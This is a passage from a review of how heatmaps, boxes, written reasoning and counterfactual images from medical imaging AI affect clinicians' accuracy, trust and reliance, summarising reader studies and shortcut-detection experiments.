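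### What a radiologist might see that the software did not

The study's main limitation is that no clinicians took part. A map that highlights healthy lung can score well on enrichment, but a radiologist might look at the same spot and see nothing abnormal. Other properties of a map, such as whether different methods agree on it, might also be more informative than enrichment.

If a radiologist rejected every flag whose heatmap was brightest outside the disease, she would throw out many correct flags. At Stanford, the brightest point of the convolutional network's map fell on the disease for 69% of the outlined findings that the network had correctly flagged, so she would have rejected the other 31%.

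She may find the features inside the highlighted area more useful. In the lung cancer study by Gandomkar and colleagues, radiologists used the words "solid" and "circumscribed" more often for the areas behind the AI's false alarms than for those on cancers it had correctly identified. A circumscribed edge could give her a reason to doubt the AI, but she could see it on the scan without a map.

### Predicting when a classifier will fail

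Maps might also help by teaching people over time what kinds of images a model gets wrong. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* with 64 people who had a technical background but were not necessarily familiar with machine learning. Participants predicted whether a classifier would report a cat in each of seven photographs and a horse in each of seven others. For each prediction, they saw 12 similar photographs with the classifier's results. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples, but nobody saw one for the photograph they were making a prediction about.

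Participants with maps were correct 60.7% of the time when predicting whether the classifier would be right, and those without maps 55.1% (p = 0.045). The classifier was wrong on 8 of the 14 photographs, so always predicting a mistake would have scored 57%. Participants instead expected it to be right in 67.3% of cases. They anticipated 79.4% of its correct detections, but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses.

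The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the mistakes, saying that participants anticipated 49.2% of false alarms and 43.8% of misses. These figures seem to describe only the participants who saw maps. If so, participants without maps anticipated 44.5% and 29.7%, and the maps helped almost entirely with the classifier's mistakes. Heatmaps would then be more useful than the overall result suggests. Even so, people with maps did no better on the mistakes than a coin toss, and Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their study design does not support firm conclusions about each type of outcome.

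The maps also changed what people paid attention to. Parts such as ears and legs made up 84% of the features that participants with maps thought the classifier used, compared with 55% for participants without maps. Those with maps mentioned colour and background less often. This shift in attention could mislead them if the classifier was failing because of poor contrast or lighting.

*HIVE* (2021), which tested Grad-CAM and three other visual explanation methods, also found that participants who saw an explanation generally believed the model's prediction was correct. It suggests confirmation bias as a reason, and notes that the study did not use domain experts or real applications.

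### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Developers have used heatmaps to find shortcuts, as in the COVID-19 study, but they could examine many films and test their suspicions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They planted shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In one case, they pasted a hospital tag onto all the training films of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to sort hands into five age groups. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to films of other age groups made the network answer "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. To count as normal, a network had to give that answer less than 10% of the time.

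The researchers compared each heatmap of a tagged film with an ideal map that marked only the tag. A similarity of 1 would mean the two were identical.

| Method | Hands, network uses the tag | Hands, network ignores it | Knees, network uses the tag | Knees, network ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
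| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also marked it, usually somewhat less, when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps resembled the ideal map slightly more for the network that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71). Somebody looking at a single film with the tag highlighted by the map therefore couldn't be confident that the model had used the tag. Grad-CAM wasn't tested, so these figures may not apply to the maps clinicians see most often.

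A doctor using a network that relies on tags may also look at a film without one. Adebayo and colleagues tested this case by comparing the two networks' maps of untagged films, and concluded that the maps would not alert anyone to the shortcut. For three of the methods the maps did differ, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But Arun and colleagues found differences of that size between retrained copies of the same network, and a doctor normally has only one network's map. When the shortcut was a blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed it, even to someone who knew about it.

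*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It too compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut. Researchers can create such a pair by planting the shortcut themselves, but a hospital that buys a finished product has no shortcut-free version to compare it with.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The median rating of a faulty model was 4 among people who saw no explanation and 3 among those who saw SmoothGrad maps. The maps seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model.

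The median rating among people with heatmaps was 3 with or without the warning. This counts somewhat against the idea that the clinicians in Jabbour's trial only needed to know that shortcuts exist, although rating a dog classifier is very different from diagnosing a patient. The only group whose median rating fell to 2 had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a model relies on a concept the user names, such as stripes.

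### One wrong answer or one faulty model

Recognising a faulty model is different from recognising a wrong answer. A model that relies on a hospital tag will often be right, and even a model that uses no shortcuts will make mistakes. Chapagai and colleagues' results suggest that many of those mistakes have ordinary-looking heatmaps.

Suppose a system raises 1,000 flags, of which 600 are right and 400 are wrong. The heatmaps highlight a corner marker for 30 of the right flags and 40 of the wrong ones. A doctor who rejects every flag with a highlighted marker avoids 40 mistakes but loses 30 correct findings, for a net gain of 10 correct answers in 1,000. She still misses the other 360 wrong flags. A flag with a highlighted marker has a 57% chance of being wrong, which is a weak basis for overruling a diagnosis.

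Someone who reviews all 1,000 maps has a much easier job, because 70 maps with the same bright corner form an obvious pattern and the reviewer doesn't have to decide which of the 70 flags are wrong. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a visible shortcut to choose images that contain it and draw the maps for the diagnosis it seems to predict. Maps can also highlight a marker that the model ignores, so the reviewer should then remove or swap the marker and rerun the model.

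## When do explanations mislead users or lose their trust?

A heatmap that leaves average accuracy unchanged can still do harm if it leads doctors to accept some wrong advice or reject some correct advice while helping them on other films. Kayser and colleagues found such a pattern. Their readers were about as accurate overall with AI advice alone as with an added heatmap, written explanation or both, but differences appeared when the researchers separated the films by whether the advice was correct and how good the explanation was.

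### Four combinations of advice and explanation

Three radiologists had rated every explanation for correctness. They judged how correctly the map or text explained the advice when the advice was right, and how correctly it pointed to features relevant to the suggested finding when the advice was wrong. A map can therefore get a high rating even when the advice is wrong, for example by marking a white area that resembles pneumonia but is something else. Kayser and colleagues split the ratings at the median and named the four combinations of right or wrong advice with a high or low explanation rating.

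| Name | Advice | Rating of the explanation | Example from the study | Effect on readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Wrong | Low | The AI suggests a partly collapsed lung | The poor explanation helps them notice the mistake |
| Confusing | Right | Low | The AI suggests aspiration (inhaled food or fluid) | They do worse than with the advice alone |
| Misleading | Wrong | High | The AI suggests bleeding into the air spaces of the lung | They tend to accept the wrong finding |
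| Convincing | Right | High | The AI suggests pneumonia | They tend to accept the right finding |

On the confusing and misleading films combined, readers with a map were 4.9 percentage points less accurate than readers with the advice alone. On the revealing and convincing films, readers with both a map and text were 6.3 points more accurate than readers with the advice alone (the paper gives 4.3 elsewhere) and 4.5 points more accurate than readers with a map alone. The gap between 6.3 and 4.5 suggests that a map by itself added only about 1.8 points on these films.

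Text explanations alone caused the most over-reliance. When the advice was wrong, readers with text were 6.2 points less accurate than readers with maps and 7.3 points less accurate than readers with both. If the wrong advice came with a highly rated text, readers were 10.1 points more likely to agree with it than if they saw no explanation. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, readers with text did 6.6 points better than readers with maps. Both results fit a general tendency to agree with advice when it came with text. Readers with text accepted the advice 67.3% of the time, against an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

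This may be partly because the software received the predicted finding first and then generated an explanation for it, using a model trained on sentences from real radiology reports. It could therefore write a fluent argument that the patient had pneumonia whether or not that was true.

Some of these effects were no longer significant after Kayser and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, although the benefit of combining a map with text remained for the revealing and convincing films. They also did not randomly assign a good or bad map to each film, and a film on which the classifier produces a poor map may be unusual in other ways. Their analysis partly addresses this problem by allowing for differences in difficulty between films.

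### What the readers preferred

After the test, participants ranked the four versions of the system from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

| Version | Average rank | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 39% | 2% |
| Map and text | 2.05 | 40% | 9% |
| Advice alone | 2.98 | 14% | 48% |
| Map | 3.11 | 7% | 41% |

Participants also thought that the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both used the same classifier. They trusted text most and were most likely to accept wrong advice when it came with text. Explanations also increased the average time per film, from 36.0 seconds with the advice alone to 39.6 with a map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both.

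Readers noticed when a bad map had helped them. Those who correctly rejected wrong advice rated a map as more useful the less correct it was. Ratings of text explanations did not follow this pattern, probably because a misplaced patch of colour is easier to recognise as a warning than a sentence that sounds like a colleague's report.

### Correct for the patient, faithful to the model

Kayser and colleagues compared explanations that differed in correctness, but they did not test whether the maps were faithful. All four combinations could occur with a perfectly faithful map. For example, the classifier might wrongly suggest bleeding because of a hazy area that resembles it, and the map might mark that area. The map would be faithful to the model, so a more faithful method could not improve it. A radiologist would rate it highly, and it would make the wrong advice more convincing.

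A faithful map can also lead a doctor to reject a correct diagnosis. If the classifier recognised pneumonia partly from a wire that happened to appear alongside it, the map would mark the wire, and the doctor might reject the finding. She would have learned something true about the model, but this patient would have been better off if she had not seen the map. To help her decide about individual patients, maps need to look less plausible when the model is wrong than when it is right, a property Jin and colleagues call informative plausibility.

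How much over-reliance a study finds also depends on its reference answers. Kayser and colleagues' three radiologists agreed only moderately about which findings were present, and the researchers used the majority vote. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), measured over-reliance was 15.6% with the original labels on 50 images, but 7.8% with an independent reference on the 27 unambiguous ones. On three images where the AI had reported disease, 101 apparent cases of over-reliance became justified agreement under the new reference. On two images where it had reported none, 51 cases changed from justified agreement to over-reliance. Part of the overall fall came from leaving out ambiguous images rather than from changing the labels.

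### Boxes and prototype images

RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) summarises an experiment in which Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation. The participants were 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays, first without help and then with advice from a simulated AI, which was right on six and wrong on two. One group saw a box around the area that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw a prototype, which was a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found the two X-rays similar.

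| | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was right, boxes roughly halved physicians' errors. When it was wrong, accuracy was very low in both groups, and the small difference between them could easily be due to chance. Only a quarter of the advice was wrong, so the study had less power to detect a difference in those cases.

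The errors that came with wrong advice cannot all be attributed to the explanations. Every physician saw some explanation, so the study has no figure for advice alone. The researchers also did not record a diagnosis before the advice appeared. Some films were hard to read. Even when the advice correctly named a rib fracture, only 64% of physicians with boxes and 46% of those with prototypes got the diagnosis right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, explains that agreement with the AI does not show whether the user was already right or how the advice changed the answer.

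Prinster and colleagues' main evidence of a risk is that boxes raised physicians' "simple trust" in both right and wrong advice. This measure combines agreement with speed. In simplified form, a physician who fully accepts the advice after 10 seconds scores 10, one who fully accepts it after 20 seconds scores 5, and one who rejects it after 20 seconds scores −5. The researchers interpret a high score as a sign that the physician relied on the advice without verifying it.

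Physicians may also answer faster with a box because it shows them where to look, so they need less time to check the finding properly. Those with boxes spent about 19 seconds when the advice was right and 20 when it was wrong, compared with 23 and 24 for those with prototypes. We can't tell from these times whether physicians checked faster or didn't check at all. It is still worrying that boxes sped up agreement with wrong advice, because a thorough check should often have ended in disagreement.

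Radiologists drew the boxes and chose the prototypes, so neither explanation was based on a model's reasoning. The experiment therefore cannot show that either faithful or unfaithful maps are harmful, but it does show that physicians respond to a mark on the film and to the kind of explanation that comes with it, even when no model produced either.

### How radiologists used heatmaps in mammography

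*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* hid the AI's suggestion and the heatmap behind buttons and recorded when each of 92 radiologists opened them. Reader studies usually put the map on the screen and assume that people look at it. The radiologists rated both breasts on 15 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 2 means a harmless finding and 5 means a very probable cancer. The AI suggested a rating for each breast, and 8 of the 30 suggestions were deliberately wrong.

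The radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where one was available and kept it open for an average of 13% of the reading time. Most commonly, in 52% of cases, they opened the heatmap first and then the AI's suggestion. They used the reverse order in only 9%. Most of them therefore seem to have used the heatmap as a guide to the image rather than as a check on the AI's answer, since someone checking an answer would normally want to know it first.

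Some groups could also open a chart of features such as the shape and margin of a mass, but they looked at it for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases. The researchers suggest that experts prefer explanations that resemble the images they already work with, because these take less effort to understand. A senior radiologist had drawn these heatmaps too, so their lack of a significant effect on errors is weak evidence about the maps that software produces.

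### A poor AI in radiography

A heatmap can unsettle people even before they know what the AI concluded. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays and in some hospitals also report on them. Each participant read three examinations of the hand, arm or elbow, chosen at random from 21. They judged the X-rays alone, then with a heatmap, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its stated confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations (57.1%).

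| | X-rays alone | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Radiographers, AI right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

The heatmap did the clearest harm on examinations that showed disease or injury, where accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after participants saw the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after they saw the AI's diagnosis. Rainey and colleagues write that the heatmap lowered accuracy on all occasions, but the table shows a small rise among radiographers when the AI was right. Participants saw the heatmap before they knew the AI's diagnosis, so a coloured area could mark either a fracture the AI had detected or an area it had analysed without detecting one. The later rise in accuracy may also be partly because participants saw all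 the images of an examination again before the diagnosis appeared.

Students said the heatmap had changed their minds in 23.5% of cases, compared with 14.3% for radiographers. After the diagnosis, the figures were 32.7% and 19.3%. Students were also more likely than radiographers to say that they had reconsidered their answer but kept it. However, the students' accuracy fell after they saw the heatmap, whether the AI was right or wrong.

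Trust fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5 in both groups, from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers. This was a sensible reaction to an AI that was wrong so often, although it had, on average, improved participants' accuracy. Sixteen of the 94 participants did not give a final trust rating. The study took place online, and 43% of participants read the X-rays on a mobile phone, so accuracy in a hospital would probably be higher.

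### Task experts and other users

Experience partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The AI's first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and 24.8% among moderately experienced ones. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

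The radiography results show a similar pattern. When the AI was wrong, students lost 9.6 points of accuracy between their first and last answers, and qualified radiographers lost 4.3. Radiographers also gained 16.4 points on examinations showing disease or injury, while students lost 3.4. But these comparisons are imprecise, and the two groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

Task experts also seem better at recognising which advice was useful. In Prinster and colleagues' study, physicians rated each piece of advice on a scale from −4 to 4. Radiologists rated correct advice about 1.2 points higher than wrong advice, while the other physicians rated it about 0.4 points higher. But many radiologists still gave the wrong diagnosis when the advice was wrong, so being better at judging advice did not reliably protect them from being misled.

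Radiologists and non-radiologists reacted differently to the AI's stated confidence, which the researchers set at random between 65% and 94%. When the AI's advice was right, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with prototypes only if the stated confidence was high, while radiologists did so only if it was low. Prinster and colleagues suggest that a box shown with high confidence sways non-experts, while experts are particularly sceptical of a prototype shown with low confidence. This is plausible, but the pattern is complicated enough to need a second study.

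Unlike some other studies, *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) found that clinicians' behaviour towards the AI and their performance in diagnosing breast cancer did not depend on age or experience. The study had 28 participants in varied roles, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Experience probably helps most when it lets clinicians form a firm judgment from the image, and a year of practice in another branch of medicine may not do that.

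### An explanation taken as a sign of competence

People might follow explained advice partly because they take the explanation as evidence that the AI is competent, which makes them more willing to agree whatever the explanation contains. Kayser and colleagues' results on text explanations fit this account well, since participants overestimated the AI with text relative to the AI with saliency maps and followed more of its mistakes.

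*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help. Some of the model's answers included a supporting citation. Physicians agreed with the model more often when it gave a citation, whether its advice was right or wrong. Among physicians whose own answer was wrong, 34% adopted right advice without a citation and 77% adopted it with one. Among those whose own answer was right, 92% resisted wrong advice without a citation, but only 35% resisted it with one. The answers with citations may have differed in other ways, such as in their level of detail, so the citations may not explain the whole difference.

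*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that combines several kinds of data, shows the same pattern with explanations. People followed correct advice 67.8% of the time with the simplest display and 77.4% with the most detailed one. They also followed wrong advice more often with the detailed display, 64.6% of the time compared with 56.2%. The gap between the two rates, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, grew only from 11.6 points to 12.8.

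There is weaker evidence that heatmaps increase trust by making the AI seem competent. Kayser and colleagues' participants liked maps least and thought the AI was less accurate with maps than with text. A crude patch of colour may not look like a competent colleague's work. In Prinster and colleagues' study, boxes increased simple trust but did not significantly change how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses.

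### Confirmation of a first impression

Doctors may also use an explanation to support what they already believe. They would then find a map reasonable if it marks an area they suspected and mistaken if it marks another. This could cause both over-reliance and under-reliance, depending on whether their first impression was right.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) tested the tendency with AI estimates that came without explanations. 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The closer the AI's estimate was to an expert's original one, the closer the expert's final answer was to the AI's, with a slope of 0.61 between the two distances.

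That slope alone is weak evidence of bias. Suppose an expert always gives the AI's estimate a weight *w* and her own estimate the remaining weight. Then

$$|\text{final} - \text{AI}| = (1-w)\,|\text{own} - \text{AI}|$$

With a weight of 0.39, the slope would be exactly 0.61 even if an expert treated advice the same whether or not it agreed with her own estimate. Rosbach and colleagues recognised this problem and estimated the weights separately. When the AI's estimate was close to the expert's own, the AI's had a weight of 0.60 and the expert's had a weight of 0.25. When the two were further apart, the weights were 0.43 for the AI's estimate and 0.47 for the expert's.

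These figures support the idea of confirmation, but two numbers that are nearly the same are hard to separate statistically. A more direct measure of how far the experts moved towards the AI averaged 0.55 for close advice and 0.49 for distant advice, a modest difference. Experts also have good reason to discount an estimate far from their own, since it is more likely to be wrong if their own judgment is any good. They were more confident when the AI agreed with them (3.87 against 3.24 on a five-point scale), even though the AI was sometimes only repeating their error.

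Rosbach and colleagues also describe earlier experiments that are more directly relevant to explanations. In one by Wysocki and colleagues, clinicians decided whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. They used the AI's explanations to justify their initial decisions but kept those decisions when the explanations contradicted them. In another, by Rosenbacke, physicians almost never revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI confirmed, and such cases made up two thirds of all errors. Many of these errors would probably have happened without the AI, because the physicians had already made them, but the AI's confirmation deprived them of a chance to reconsider.

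An explanation that contradicts a clinician's view can affect them without changing their decision. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of AI advice on treatment, clinicians found cases more difficult when they saw the AI's recommendations and explanations. The researchers suggest that the explanations prompted clinicians to consider more factors, especially when the explanations clashed with their own view of the patient. This could help on a difficult case but would waste time on an easy one.

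Time pressure may replace a bias towards one's own opinion with a bias towards the AI's. When Rosbach and colleagues added a countdown, the experts moved further towards the AI's estimates on average (0.55 instead of 0.49), while the link with their own first estimates became weaker. They seem to have had less time to defend their own opinion and to have followed the AI more indiscriminately.

### Attention drawn away from unmarked areas

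A mark on an image could also make a doctor search the rest of it less carefully. If the AI marks one nodule and misses another, she may find the first quickly and stop looking. Eye-tracking studies can test whether doctors search less carefully by recording where they look.

A mammography study found that AI support shifted radiologists' attention as expected. According to the abstract on Cancer.fr, they fixated on 11.1% of the breast area without AI support and 9.5% with it, while their time on the lesion rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds. Yet they became better at detecting cancer. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) concludes that their search had become more efficient. The study set contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, and Diagnostic Imaging (2025) notes that this may have affected how the radiologists searched. A narrower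 search could do more harm when the AI misses a cancer, and an average over all images can hide that harm.

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found the opposite shift on chest X-rays. Three radiologists read 180 films with boxes around possible nodules and, at least two weeks later, the same films without boxes. On films where the box was correct, they looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner with the box, but spent 4.9 seconds longer on the film and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. They apparently kept searching after finding the marked spot. However, all three read the films with boxes first, so some of the difference may come from reading familiar films faster the second time.

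The study also included 12 films with a lesion that the simulated AI had failed to mark. Two of the radiologists found slightly more of these lesions in the session with boxes. The third found 2 of the 12 in that session and 8 in the session without boxes. These films had no boxes to draw the radiologist's eye away from the lesion. The radiologist may instead have read the absence of a box as advice that the film was clear. Matsumoto and colleagues did not analyse eye movements on these films in their main comparison, and one reader is too few for a general conclusion. But the example shows why a missed lesion is not by itself evidence of distraction.

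Of the three mechanisms, attention has been measured most directly, but with the least consistent results. A diffuse heatmap would probably not narrow a doctor's search, because it leaves little or nothing unmarked. It could still affect how willing she is to accept the advice.

### When distrust does the harm

A doctor who rejects correct advice from an AI can harm a patient as badly as one who accepts wrong advice, though warnings about AI in medicine concentrate on over-reliance. Suppose 90 of a classifier's 100 flags are correct, but odd-looking saliency maps make a doctor suspicious. If she rejects 20 of the correct flags and 5 of the wrong ones, she makes 25 mistakes, compared with 10 if she had accepted every flag. In 20 of those 25 cases, the classifier had found the disease and the patient may go untreated.

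This danger is realistic because when a system is usually right, most of the advice users reject can be correct, even if they reject wrong advice more readily. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where the AI was right 75% of the time, people overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. In the mammography pilot, radiologists were wrong 70% of the time when they disagreed with the AI, compared with 23% when they agreed.

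The pilot's accuracy figures also imply that nearly half of the radiologists' errors were on breasts for which the AI had suggested the right rating. Some of these radiologists had not opened the suggestion, but many had seen it and chosen another rating. About a quarter of all ratings that were too low came from radiologists who had seen a correct suggestion and chosen a lower rating. This tended to happen when the correct rating was 4 or 5, the ratings that call for a biopsy, and almost always with radiologists who read at least five mammograms a week. Regular practice may make radiologists confident enough to overrule the AI when they shouldn't.

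Explanations can contribute to such distrust without revealing any fault in the model, as in Kayser and colleagues' confusing cases. In the myopathy study, five of seven radiologists distrusted a classifier that was right on about 95% of scans. A doctor who sees several strange maps may start rejecting the model's advice without looking at the maps. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after seeing errors, even when the system was performing as expected. Even accurate systems make mistakes, so users who abandon one after its first few errors will lose most of its benefit.

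Rainey and colleagues recommend showing clinicians examples of an AI's mistakes during training, because manufacturers may present only cases on which their product does well. The examples would have to include right advice with odd-looking maps and wrong advice with convincing ones, or users could learn to trust a map's appearance too much. General warnings may not be enough. In the mammography pilot, some radiologists watched a video about the pitfalls of medical AI, its strengths, or both, but their errors did not differ significantly from those of radiologists who watched no video.

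## Do other kinds of explanation serve clinicians better?

A heatmap mainly helps a doctor decide where to look. Other kinds of explanation are meant to support other actions, such as checking an argument, finding out what the AI responded to, or ordering another test. Ud Din and colleagues found some signs that these alternatives work better. In several of the studies they reviewed, explanations based on similar cases or named clinical concepts were associated with better decisions and better opinions of the AI. But many of these studies were very small, and Prinster and Mahmood's experiment on boxes and prototypes, *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI* (2024), found that prototype X-rays did worse than boxes when the AI's advice was right.

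### Step-by-step reasoning in words

A written explanation can make specific claims about the patient that a doctor can check against the scan. In the study by Kayser and colleagues, text without a saliency map caused the most over-reliance. The software in that study wrote its explanations after the classifier had made its prediction, whereas large language models can write out their reasoning before giving a diagnosis.

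In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reasoning helps radiologists. They gave an early-2024 version of GPT-4 a short case description with CT or MRI images, and prompted it in three ways. The standard prompt produced one diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second produced five possible diagnoses, each with a brief justification. The third produced step-by-step reasoning, known as chain of thought, that averaged 189 words. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to one of these formats or to no AI. Each radiologist typed a diagnosis for each of 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge.

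Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the standard output. The second comparison is the fairer test of the explanation, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the true effect could be tiny or very large.

The prompts also changed the advice itself. The AI's diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, 15 with the standard prompt, and 13 with the list of diagnoses, counting only the first one listed. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI. Most cells contain a range because the paper reports correct and incorrect explanations separately.

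| Format | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

When the AI was right, radiologists who followed it answered correctly, so the middle column also gives their accuracy. The last column doesn't directly give accuracy, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong diagnosis could replace it with another wrong one. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was at most 70% on cases where the AI was wrong.

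Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the AI's errors. The table supports this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not with the standard output, because radiologists shown the standard output followed wrong advice about as often as those shown the reasoning. Based on the percentages, correct answers that matched right advice made up about 74% of all answers in the reasoning group and 67% in the standard group. That difference is large enough to account for the whole 7.2 points, and more than half of the difference arose because the reasoning group received right advice on one more case.

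The researchers also compared the groups on cases where the diagnosis and explanation were equally correct in every format. Judging from the percentages, there were probably only eight such cases. Accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning, 89.6% with the standard output and 95.8% with the list, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues reasonably object that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format made the most difference. But without those cases, there is little evidence that the explanation itself helped, rather than the better advice that came with it.

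The AI alone also outperformed every group of radiologists, so anything that made them agree with it more often would have tended to raise their accuracy.

Radiologists given the list usually followed the first diagnosis even when it was wrong, although the right one was second in three cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages people from considering other diagnoses. The result is a useful warning because doctors routinely list possible diagnoses, and doing so seems a natural way to keep an open mind.

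AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases with help from language models. Higher-quality rationales lowered the odds of rejecting a correct suggestion by 21% but raised the odds of accepting a wrong one by 71%. In one case, the AI mistook a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura for a synovial sarcoma and argued well for that diagnosis, and four of five readers accepted it. Greater reader expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

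Written reasoning can also be unfaithful, as Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge. If the text mentions a lesion's smooth edge, a doctor can check the edge on the scan, but not whether it influenced the model's diagnosis.

### Pictures of a different answer

A counterfactual image shows how a film would have to look for the AI to give a different answer. If the AI has flagged pneumonia, the counterfactual might show the same chest with clearer lungs. DeGrave and colleagues made counterfactuals by hand when they swapped the side markers on COVID-19 films, but they already suspected that the model was using the markers. Software can produce an altered film without anyone guessing first what the model used.

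Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, did this with two image generators. One learns to turn normal chest X-rays into X-rays with pneumonia, and the other learns the reverse. During training, two further networks learn to distinguish generated X-rays from real ones, which pushes the generators towards realistic results. Each altered X-ray also goes through the opposite generator, and the software penalises any difference between that generator's output and the original X-ray. This discourages changes unrelated to pneumonia, such as moving the patient's shoulders.

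So far, the generators have learned how sick and healthy films differ, which may not be what the classifier uses. Mertes and colleagues therefore add a penalty based on the classifier's own output. For a normal film turned into one with pneumonia, it is

$$(p_{\text{normal}} - 0)^2 + (p_{\text{pneumonia}} - 1)^2$$

where the two values of *p* are the classifier's probabilities for the altered film. If the classifier gives the altered film a 60% chance of pneumonia, the penalty is 0.4² + 0.4², or 0.32. At 95%, it falls to 0.005. With this penalty, 95% of the altered films changed the classifier's answer, compared with 38% without it.

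The researchers tested the images on 118 people recruited online, only eight of whom had any experience in health care. Each participant saw one kind of explanation: counterfactuals, LIME maps, or maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's score back through the network and assigns each neuron a share. For each of 12 X-rays, participants moved a slider that gradually blended the X-ray into the counterfactual or heatmap, then predicted whether the AI would diagnose pneumonia. The AI was right on six and wrong on the other six.

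Participants with counterfactuals were better at predicting the AI's answers, by about 1.5 standard deviations. However, a counterfactual nearly reveals the answer. If moving the slider makes the lungs cloudier, the AI must have classified the original film as normal, because the altered film is supposed to get the opposite answer. Participants learned the AI's decision after each prediction, so they had 12 chances to work this out. The heatmaps had no equivalent clue, since they showed only positive attributions.

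A second result is more convincing. Mertes and colleagues asked participants what they thought the AI paid attention to, and those shown counterfactuals were more likely to mention cloudiness or clear lungs. Those shown heatmaps often named locations instead, and one listed "the spine, heart, abdomen, and the armpits". Counterfactuals can therefore show what the model responded to, which critics say heatmaps leave out. The study did not test whether counterfactuals help anyone diagnose, and it had no group without explanations.

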